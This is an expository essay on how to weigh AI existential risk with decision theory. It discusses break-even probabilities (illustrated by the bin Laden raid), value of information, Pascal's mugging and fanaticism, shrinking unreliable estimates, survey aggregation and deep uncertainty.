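The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed sharply about the risk from AI. The organisers also asked them, at the start and at the end, how they would divide three sets of resources: an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers who could work on anything, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything to avoid catastrophes.

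Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share every time, with one exception. At the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. This is probably because the $10,000 and the researchers would add to existing work, while the $50 billion would fund work from scratch. Superforecasters may have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but that AI's existing funding was further below what it should be.

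The wording may also explain part of the difference, since the $10,000 question was about existential risk and the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk. Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100 (0.38% against 0.074%), but that nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%).

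Two groups whose median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight mostly agreed on where the next dollar should go. They were dividing money already set aside for preventing catastrophes, so they could have agreed on every share and still disagreed about whether to take another billion dollars from schools or hospitals. Their answers also date from 2022, and the best use of extra money can change as soon as funders act on such answers.

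### The break-even probability and the bin Laden raid

Whether to take a precaution often depends on the *break-even probability*, at which its expected benefit equals its cost. For the $450 fire insurance policy on the $300,000 house, this is 0.15% if the owner cares only about the money. That lies between the owner's estimate and the electrician's, so their disagreement affects whether the policy seems worth buying. If the policy cost $100, both would recommend buying it, and they wouldn't need to settle the disagreement.

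American officials faced a far harder version of this choice in early 2011, when the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. When President Obama asked his advisers how likely this was, their answers ranged from about 35% to 95%, with a median of 75%, according to *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015). The leader of the CIA's bin Laden team gave the highest figure, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. Analysts assigned to argue the sceptical case gave the lowest. Obama complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion", and put the odds at 50/50.

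Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) that Obama was too pessimistic. If four of the reported estimates (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) were equally credible, he should have averaged them, which gives 69%. Tetlock suspects that if friends had given Obama the same range of odds on a basketball team, he would have called it a three-to-one favourite.

Whether the right figure was 50% or 69% mattered only if the break-even probability lay between them. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, write the expected value of such a decision as

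p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure),

where *p* is the chance of success and failure has a negative value. The sum is zero when *p* equals the cost of failure divided by the cost of failure plus the benefit of success. If killing or capturing bin Laden was worth as much as a failed raid would cost, the break-even probability was 50%. If success was worth three times as much, it was 25%, and even the most sceptical adviser's estimate was high enough. At 50%, the sceptics' estimates would have counted against a raid and Morell's in favour.

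The raid could also have failed with bin Laden there. Suppose the team had an 80% chance of getting him if he was in the compound. If the raid needed a 50% overall chance of success to break even, the chance that he was there had to be at least 62.5%, which is higher than Morell's estimate.

Obama ordered the raid, so if he meant 50/50 as an estimate and was weighing expected benefits, his break-even probability must have been 50% or lower. Raising his estimate to 69% would have made him more comfortable but wouldn't have changed his decision. Michael Leiter, who headed the National Counterterrorism Center, seems to have reasoned similarly. In Bob Woodward's account, quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), someone objected that Leiter's estimate of 40% was low, and he replied that it was "38 percent better than we have ever had before". A president who expected no better opportunity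 could reasonably act on a lower probability.

The difficult part was putting a value on success and failure, because officials had no agreed way to weigh bin Laden's death against the lives of the soldiers and the damage to relations with Pakistan. In interviews described by Perry, in *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, Mike Mullen, who then chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "bet the presidency" decision and said Obama would have lost the 2012 election if it had gone badly. Bombing the compound would have endangered fewer Americans but might have left no body to prove who had died, so each option had its own break-even probability.

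The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, rejects this reading. He denies that Obama concluded the odds were 50/50, and stresses that the president had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. According to The Washington Times, Obama later told CBS that it had been "a 55/45 situation" and that "we could not say definitively that bin Laden was there". The second remark suggests that the numbers may have been a figure of speech. But even on Kay's reading, Obama must have judged the chance good enough to justify the risk. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, points out that nobody can coherently support a policy without making that judgement. It is easier than choosing between 55% and 75%, because it only requires deciding whether the chance is above or below the break-even point.

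*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for the faster growth that advanced AI might bring. It notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% while their companies continue to develop AI. They may think the benefits justify that much risk, or that rivals would build the same systems anyway, so one company stopping would do little to reduce the danger. The second defence concerns addressability, and a higher or lower estimate of p(doom) would not answer it.

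### When a better estimate is worth waiting for

Obama could also have waited for more intelligence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the *value of information* as how much the information would reduce the expected loss from a decision if the decision-maker made the best use of it. Information that could not change the decision has no value under this definition, however much it improves the estimate.

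*Bellman Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a choice among three options at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. When an automated test fails, a new change to the code may have broken something, or the test may be unreliable. Ignoring the failure wastes two hours if the change was at fault. Undoing the change wastes one hour if it wasn't. Asking a person to look takes 15 minutes either way. The option that wastes the least time on average is to ignore the failure if the chance of a real fault is below 12.5%, undo the change if it is above 75%, and ask a person in between. An estimate of 30% when the true chance is 50% therefore still leads to the right choice, but an estimate of 80% when the true chance is 70% leads to the wrong one.

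Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted Obama's advisers to give both their estimates and how far those estimates might move in the coming month. They sketch three situations in which analysts start at 70%. If we add a break-even probability, we can work out what waiting would be worth in each. A break-even probability of 50% is convenient because a failed raid then does exactly as much harm as a successful one does good.

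If the analysts have run out of sources, further study might leave them 60%, 70% or 80% sure that bin Laden is there. The president would order the raid at any of those figures, so he gains nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that further study has a 5% chance of showing that bin Laden is somewhere else, a 20% chance of lowering their confidence to 50% and a 75% chance of raising it to 80%. The 5% chance of avoiding a pointless raid is worth the delay only if the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime is below about 11%. If the analysts have a 15% chance of proving he is absent, a 35% chance of proving he is there and a 50% chance of learning nothing, the president should wait unless the chance of losing the opportunity exceeds about 27%.

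By February 2011 the CIA had nearly run out of sources. According to Kompas (2011), the analyst who led the hunt told his superiors that they could keep trying, but that the information was unlikely to get much better and the opportunity would not last forever. His confidence was as high as 80%, but his advice to stop waiting would have been just as good at 60% if the break-even probability was below 60%.

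McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to identify which information about AI would be worth having. They interviewed experts to find questions whose answers would bear on whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change their forecasts. On average, the experts' questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The sample was small, and even a question nine times as informative as another may change a forecast very little.

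The researchers also call their measure the value of information, but it measures how much an answer would improve a forecast, whether or not that affects a decision. A government that would accept at most a 1-in-10,000 (0.01%) chance of extinction has no use for an answer that moves its estimate from 3% to 1%, since both are above its limit. Moving the estimate from 0.02% to 0.005% is a much smaller change, but it could determine whether the government needs a costly precaution.

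The most useful question also depends on whose mind has to change. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would turn out, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A legislature that needs votes from both groups may have to fund both kinds of evidence.

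### A likely catastrophe that nobody can prevent

A catastrophe can be very likely and still not be worth trying to prevent. If the earlier example also included a risk C, with a 50% chance of ending humanity and no known way of reducing it, C's addressability would be zero and money spent on it would be wasted. The budget would still be best spent on risk B, even though the chance of surviving all the risks would fall from 0.8955 to about 0.448. Hadshar makes the same point about AI, that if the risk is completely intractable, it doesn't matter whether it is high or low.

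That is true for a fund director who can spend money only on preventing extinction, but it may not be for a donor choosing between the fund and a hospital. Risk C halves the benefit of preventing A or B, since half the time humanity would die out anyway, but patients who recover this year benefit whatever happens later. The more likely an unpreventable catastrophe is, the stronger the case for spending on people alive now.

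People can often reduce the harm from a disaster even when they cannot make it less likely, unless the disaster is human extinction. Nobody can stop a hurricane, but a good forecast is valuable because it gives people time to board up their windows and leave. An AI catastrophe that crippled power grids and hospitals might be similar. A government that could not prevent it could still store fuel and medicine, so it would want to know how likely the catastrophe was.

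A claim that nothing can be done also needs evidence. Suppose the fund's director thinks a new kind of research has a 10% chance of working against risk C, and that if it works, spending the whole budget on it would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. The expected reduction is two points, so C's ratio is 0.50 / 0.02, or 25. That is far below B's ratio of 65, so all the money should go to C even though it will probably achieve nothing. The chance of surviving all three risks would then be 0.459, compared with 0.448 if the money went to B. A risk must be at least 20% to fall by 20 points, so here C's high probability does help the case for trying. Some AI safety researchers reason similarly when they plan for the worlds in which their work would matter most.

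The director could do even better by first running a small pilot study to show whether the research would work. If the pilot succeeded, the director would spend the whole budget on C, and if it failed, on B. A free and perfectly reliable pilot would raise the overall chance of survival to about 0.465. A more precise estimate of risk C's probability would help much less, because the director would still want to fund the research whether that probability was 40% or 60%.

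## Expected value arguments for acting on unlikely catastrophes

A fund director who bets the whole budget on research that will probably fail is reasoning by expected value. Many people who want more work on AI safety reason the same way about catastrophes they think unlikely. Their argument has four premises:

1. People can value outcomes on a single scale, so they can say how many times worse one is than another.
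2. They can assign a credence to each outcome.
3. Some effort open to them would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe.
4. They should choose the option with the greatest expected value.

By an expected value argument, people should try to prevent an unlikely catastrophe if the harm it would cause, multiplied by how much their effort would reduce its probability, exceeds the good they could do with the same money and time elsewhere.

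Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and a research programme would remove a hundredth of that risk. The chance of extinction would fall from 0.1% to 0.099%, a drop of one in 100,000, so the programme would save 80,000 lives in expectation, although it would almost certainly save nobody. It could still compare well with a very good charity. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) quotes a 2019 estimate that a charity handing out bed nets against malaria prevents one young child's death for about every $3,710 it receives. At that price, saving 80,000 lives costs about $297 million, so the research saves more lives per dollar in expectation if it costs less than that.

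### Values, credences and effects

The value of the outcome is most disputed when it includes people who don't exist yet. If 10 billion people lived in each century for the next billion years, there would be 100 million billion of them. Counting them all, the research programme saves a trillion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. One objection is that humanity is unlikely to last that long. If every century carries a 10% risk of extinction, the expected future is only about ten centuries, or 100 billion lives. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance that later centuries become safe enough for humanity to last the full billion years raises the expected number to 100 trillion. The total stays very large even if a long future is very unlikely, which some people find persuasive and others find suspicious. Those who find it suspicious can still make the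 argument by counting only the 8 billion people alive now.

Other critics deny that anyone can assign a probability to AI extinction. A defender can reply that a funder only has to compare the risk with the break-even probability, which is about 0.01% if the research costs $30 million and the alternative is bed nets. This doesn't help someone whose estimates range from far below 0.01% to far above it, and some decision theorists would then use rules that don't require probabilities.

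The effort might also backfire. A technique that makes AI models follow instructions more reliably also makes them better products, and the profits could pay for faster development. Suppose the programme has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by a hundredth and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then 8,000 lives, a tenth of what it seemed, and at 50/50 it is zero. Larger stakes don't help, because they multiply the harm of backfiring as much as the benefit of success. This seems to me the most underrated objection in practice, though it counts against particular projects and not against prevention in general.

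### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have mostly attacked the fourth premise. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) dramatises a puzzle that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named in a blog post two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in 1,000, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times as much. Pascal sensibly replies that he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

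The mugger then claims to have magical powers. When he asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and he values every extra happy day equally. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for it. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days and his loss is one, so he gives up the wallet because he cannot find a flaw in the mathematics.

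Pascal reasoned better earlier in the conversation, when he lowered his credence as the promise grew. His mistake, arguably, was to agree to a single credence for promises of any size before he had heard the size. If his credence always fell faster than the reward rose, no promise would be worth the wallet. But for it to keep falling that fast, he would have to be completely certain that the mugger's powers have some limit. If he gave even a one-in-10³⁰ chance that the mugger could and would deliver any number of days, the mugger could promise 10³² days, and the expected reward would be at least 100 days.

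Pascal could also point out that some other magician might reward him for refusing. His only reason to think a reward is more likely if he hands over the wallet is the word of a man who has just tried to rob him, so the tiny probabilities roughly cancel. This reply works less well when there is real evidence about which action helps. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) updates the story with a stranger in a pub who wants Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on magic.

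### Fanaticism and cut-offs

Philosophers now call someone who accepts the mugger's reasoning a *fanatic*. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that for any modest benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble on it at that probability is better than getting the benefit for certain. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which would certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into running human minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. If the research has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives, a fanatic funds it and lets the person die.

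Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, answers that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors in one study were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In other experiments, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good reasons to distrust the feeling that a 1% risk of AI catastrophe is too small to bother with, but weaker reasons to accept a gamble with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, since people who misjudge small probabilities could still be right to refuse it.

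The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people may ignore tiny probabilities because they only live once. Expected value is a good guide for an insurer, whose gains and losses average out over thousands of policies, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble. Wilkinson grants that this argument has some force when people are choosing for themselves. He replies that moral decisions should be judged by how the whole world goes, and that so many people make so many choices that even very unlikely gambles eventually succeed. That reply depends on the gambles being largely independent, as they are when thousands of donors back unrelated medical projects. Efforts to prevent human extinction all bear on the same event, which can happen only once, so there is no long run in which the losses average out.

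Those who want to ignore tiny probabilities have to say how tiny. The naturalist Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century that people should disregard any chance below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance of a man of 56 dying within the next day. Any such cut-off has awkward results:

- It depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. A disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance is above Buffon's line, but if an analyst describes it as 20 different scenarios with a 1-in-20,000 chance each, all 20 fall below it.
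- It lets small risks add up. If 1,000 companies each run an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of starting the same disaster, each can ignore its own share, although together they create a risk of almost 10%.
- It makes a free precaution worthless. Someone who truly ignores a risk has no reason to remove it even at no cost, unless the rule brings ignored risks back in to break ties.

A more careful version ignores a fixed share of the probability rather than particular events. To compare two policies, it leaves out the best and worst 0.01% of possible results under each, measured by probability, and compares the rest. Dividing a disaster into 20 scenarios doesn't change the comparison, because the results are equally bad whichever scenario produces them. The rule still lets small risks from many different people add up.

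Wilkinson also gives an argument against anyone who rejects fanaticism, whether or not they use a cut-off. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying that probability by 99.9999% again, while enormously increasing the number of lives, seems better still. After nearly 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every step is an improvement, and improvements add up, this final gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must hold that at some step, no number of extra lives could make up for reducing the chance of success by a millionth. Wilkinson concedes that many people will think this a minor drawback.

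One common way to resist these arguments is to put a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be, so that each extra life adds less as the total approaches the ceiling. Beyond some point, the mugger can then barely improve the offer by promising to save more lives. But the value of saving a life then depends on how much value the world already contains, including value nobody can affect, so a donor choosing between two charities might first need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

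Philosophers haven't settled this. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible versions of the moderate view, and that the others raise problems for fanaticism too. Tarsney (2026) holds that rational people may differ considerably in how much weight they give to long shots, but may not adopt either extreme. If Tarsney is right, the fourth premise is too strong as written, because a person in a case like the research programme may choose the option with the greatest expected value but isn't irrational to decline it.

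### Shrinking an unreliable estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts that expected value matters, but in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) he objects to calculating it from a string of guesses and acting on the answer. He was arguing partly against people who told GiveWell that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones, because the stakes were so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

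He compares a new restaurant with three five-star reviews to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars. Most people would rightly trust the older one more. The beer-rating website BeerAdvocate deals with the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. By the same method, the new restaurant would score 3.97, because three good reviews aren't enough to move it far from the average, and the older one would score 4.70.

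The average here is a *prior*, meaning what someone would believe before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out for GiveWell how to combine the two when both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each is weighted by the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

adjusted estimate = (prior/σₚ² + estimate/σₑ²) ÷ (1/σₚ² + 1/σₑ²),

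where σₚ is the standard deviation of the prior and σₑ that of the estimate's error. Suppose actions of some kind typically have a value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new one has a value of 10.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | about 0.1 |

The formula gives a precise estimate nearly full weight and a wild guess almost none. This answers the mugger's argument if the likely error in his claim is as large as the claim itself. If he claims a value of X, the formula gives X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X when X is large, so his offer is worth less the more he promises.

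Shrinking estimates toward a prior matters most to people who compare many options and pick the one that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains why they will usually be disappointed, even if none of their estimates is biased. If ten projects are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, because picking the highest estimate favors projects whose value was overestimated. A funder who scans dozens of AI scenarios for the one with the highest expected value has the same problem.

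Karnofsky's answer to the mugger depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, in which a value ten standard deviations from the average is practically impossible. The formula therefore treats an enormous claim as almost certainly an error. But the good that people do seems to vary far more widely. A few vaccines and crop varieties have saved many millions of lives, while most projects achieve little. If value varies by factors of ten, we should apply the formula to the number of zeros. Suppose someone claims that an action is 10 billion times as good as a typical one, and the claim and the prior deserve equal weight. The adjusted figure has five zeros instead of ten, so the action is still about 100,000 times as good as a typical one.

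In the 80,000-life calculation, the guess that a research programme would remove a hundredth of the risk needs shrinking, but the number of people alive does not. If similar programmes in other fields typically removed one part in 10,000 of the problem they addressed, giving that prior and the guess equal weight on a logarithmic scale would reduce the estimate to about one part in 1,000. The programme would then save around 8,000 lives and be worth about $30 million, a tenth of the earlier figure but still substantial. GiveWell admits that nobody has a formal way to choose the prior. Someone who compared the programme with the best public health research rather than the average project would shrink the guess much less.

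### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Doubt about a calculation can also push a risk up. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined reports on whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. Suppose such a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. The reader also has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

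P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

Here X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, and ¬A means it is flawed. The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it were flawed, the chance of catastrophe would be only one in 1,000. The flawed case then contributes one in a million. Adding the report's one in a billion barely changes the total, so the reader should put the probability of catastrophe at about a thousand times the report's figure.

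One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that 0.1% to 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. Risk analysts are probably more careful, but hardly by a factor of millions.

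In general, a flaw could mean that the true risk is lower just as easily as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The same doubt lowers a very confident prediction of doom. It hardly changes estimates in the middle of the scale. Ord and colleagues give the example of a 10% risk, which might become 10.001%.

A second argument that doesn't depend on the first guards against flaws in the first. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the catastrophe would then have a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, this case adds only one in a billion to its overall probability.

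Karnofsky's advice seems to conflict with that of Ord and colleagues, since he lowers extravagant estimates of benefit while they raise tiny estimates of risk. But both are correcting for too much trust in a calculation, and both corrections move the answer back towards what a sensible person would have thought without it. An AI sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million should ask how likely it is that the reasoning behind that figure is mistaken. If there is a 1% chance that it is, and the risk would then be 3%, the sceptic's overall credence should be about 0.03%, 300 times the original estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should come down to about 8% if there is a one-in-five chance that they are badly wrong and the true risk is near zero.

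### Why expected value uses the mean

Someone who allows for several possibilities has a range of risks and must decide which number to act on. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is fairly safe, with a 0.1% risk of extinction, and a 10% chance that it is very dangerous, with a 20% risk. The median risk is 0.1%, because AI is probably fairly safe, but the mean is 2.09%.

Now suppose a precaution would halve the risk in either case. It would save 4 million lives in expectation if AI is fairly safe, and 800 million if AI is dangerous. Weighting those by 90% and 10% gives 83.6 million, which is half of 2.09% of 8 billion. A planner who used the median would count only 4 million and miss about 95% of the benefit. For the same reason, a homeowner who buys fire insurance cares about the average loss rather than the loss in a typical year, when there is no fire.

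Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much this choice can matter. Bates, a health economist, entered the essay for a 2022 prize offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, asking about an expanded version of Carlsmith's steps to disaster. For each step, respondents assumed that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, once someone has built human-level AI | Average answer |
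|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately sets the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. Bates then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this thousands of times. More than half of the runs gave a result below 3%. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers elsewhere can't offset it, because no probability exceeds 100%. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

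That figure is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results much more weight than the ordinary mean does. It can be a reasonable way to pool forecasts from people with similar evidence. But if the simulated results represent different ways the world might be, anyone choosing a precaution needs the ordinary mean, which was just under 10%.

The simulation also assumes that a person's answers to the six questions are unrelated. If a pessimist gives 90% at every step and an optimist gives 10%, their overall estimates are 53% and one in a million, which average about 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 1.6%, because most runs combine some of the optimist's low answers with some of the pessimist's high ones. Neither person holds those mixed views, and whatever makes the pessimist gloomy about one step probably applies to the others. In Bates's survey, multiplying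 each respondent's own six answers gives a mean of about 17%, close to the figure the simulation was supposed to correct.

The essay is more convincing about what to study. If AI is probably fairly safe but might be very dangerous, finding out which could be very valuable, because some expensive precautions make sense only in the dangerous case. Bates recommends spending more on that question and less on refining the average. Bates also points out that 1.6% is hardly reassuring, and would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried that risk of death.

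### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American intelligence officials briefed Vice-President Dick Cheney on reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance of the scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that the response mattered, not the analysis.

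Cheney's rule of treating a 1% chance as a certainty can justify action against an unlikely disaster, as expected value reasoning can, but expected value reasoning multiplies the stakes by 1%. Suppose a bomb would kill 100,000 people, and a military operation that was sure to prevent it would kill 5,000. If the plot is certain, the operation saves 95,000 more people than it kills. If the plot has a 1% chance of being real, the operation saves 1,000 people in expectation and still kills 5,000. Treating 1% as certainty overstates the expected number of people saved a hundredfold, while the number killed stays the same.

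Treating a 1% chance as a certainty does no harm when the response has only minor downsides. Even Cheney's critics could agree that a 1% chance justified questioning the scientists and watching their bank accounts. The doctrine gives different advice from expected value only when the response has serious downsides, and then its advice is inconsistent. Invading a nuclear-armed country to stop a plot would carry at least a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, so an official who followed the rule would have to treat that war as certain too. The official would also have little reason to gather more intelligence, since no probability between 1% and 100% would change the response.

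People sometimes reason similarly about AI, saying that even a 1% chance of extinction is unacceptable and concluding that any measure against it must be justified. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives equals 80 million expected deaths, which would justify very costly precautions, but not a precaution that removed almost none of the risk or had an equally large chance of causing some other disaster.

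### Whether AI risk is a tiny-probability case

In Bostrom's story, Pascal thought the mugger had a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of keeping his word. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI can be much higher. Hubinger puts it above 10% within a decade, and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38% by 2100, which is 38 times Buffon's cut-off of 0.01%. A government that believed the risk was 1%, and could cut that risk by a tenth for $1 billion, would be paying about $125 for each life it expected to save, which it could consider a bargain even if it rejected fanaticism entirely.

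For an individual the probabilities are much smaller. If 10,000 people spent their careers on AI safety and together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would reduce it by one in a million on average. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that such work is more like voting than giving in to a mugger. One vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but few people think that voting because the result matters is fanatical. The comparison is fair where many people work toward the same goal. If each of the 10,000 researchers dismissed a one-in-a-million contribution as too small to count, all of them would quit, and humanity would lose a reduction in risk worth 80 million expected lives.

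Even a careful cut-off, one that leaves out the worst 0.01% of possible results, doesn't justify ignoring a substantial risk of extinction. Suppose the risk is 5% and a researcher could reduce it to 4.999%. The cut-off removes only a small part of the 5%, and the researcher still reduces the risk that remains. Only people who think extinction itself is extremely improbable can use the rule to set it aside.

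Suppose someone does think so, and puts the risk at one in a billion. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the expected number of deaths is eight, and removing a hundredth of the risk saves less than a tenth of a life. On expected value, the bed nets are then the better choice at almost any price. The research is better only if the 100 million billion people who might live later also count, in which case it saves a million lives in expectation. This person's choice does depend on the dispute about fanaticism, provided that one in a billion still looks right after allowing for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

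## Deciding when no probability can be trusted

An official may think the chance of an AI catastrophe could be anything from one in a billion to one in ten. To work out the expected value of a precaution, the official has to pick a number, but may have no good reason to pick one over another. Analysts call this *deep uncertainty*. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the numbers to put into it. They may be able to list the possible outcomes but not say how likely each one is.

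About a century ago, the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each separated *risk*, where people can measure the odds, as in roulette, from *uncertainty*, where they can't. Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies the distinction to AI in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. He asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering.

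Sunstein also points out that uncertainty can have bounds. Officials may be confident that a risk lies between 1% and 5% but have no idea where in that range it falls. They can still decide whether to act if the whole range is above or below the break-even probability. The hard cases are those where the break-even probability falls within the range.

### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks experts should report how much they don't know as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) explains why with a six-sided die. A player has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. The roll is random, so no amount of study will tell the player which face will land upward. The player is also ignorant of what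 is on the unseen faces, but could find out by turning the die over.

Suppose someone asks the player about the chance of a star. There are three reasonable answers:

- One face in six certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6. Lohn calls this *Belief*.
- Two faces in six certainly don't, so as many as four might. After removing the evidence against a star, 4/6 remains, which he calls *Plausibility*.
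- One of the three visible faces has a star, so a player who assumes the hidden faces are similar would put the *probability* at 1/3.

Belief and Plausibility come from evidence theory, which the mathematician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. Lohn records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N).

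The same probability can therefore reflect very different states of knowledge. Experts with the triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a 25% chance of catastrophe, since 0.001 is a quarter of 0.001 + 0.003. The first expert has a good deal of evidence on each side, and their Belief, Plausibility and probability are all 0.25. The second has almost no evidence, so their Belief is 0.001 and their Plausibility is 0.997. A minister who heard only "25%" from both would not know that the second was close to guessing.

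The ignorant expert's 25% also depends on Lohn's formula, which leaves ignorance out. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give 49.9% for the same triplet, and about 42% instead of 33% for the star. With so little evidence, the estimate depends more on the choice of formula than on what the expert knows.

Triplets might also show where people disagree. Lohn gives the estimates of the sceptical and worried groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk as 0.1% and 25%. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], the two groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only on how strong the evidence against it was. Lohn doubts that this is the real explanation, because the groups gave different arguments on both sides, but nobody asked them the questions that would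 settle it. He wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against a scenario, as well as how probable it is.

High Plausibility means only that there is little evidence against something, so any disaster that nobody has studied will have high Plausibility. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures for AI may motivate more aggressive policy. On their own, they would be a poor reason for it, because many other unstudied dangers could have equally high figures.

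### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Lohn shows that how certain a listener should be depends heavily on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

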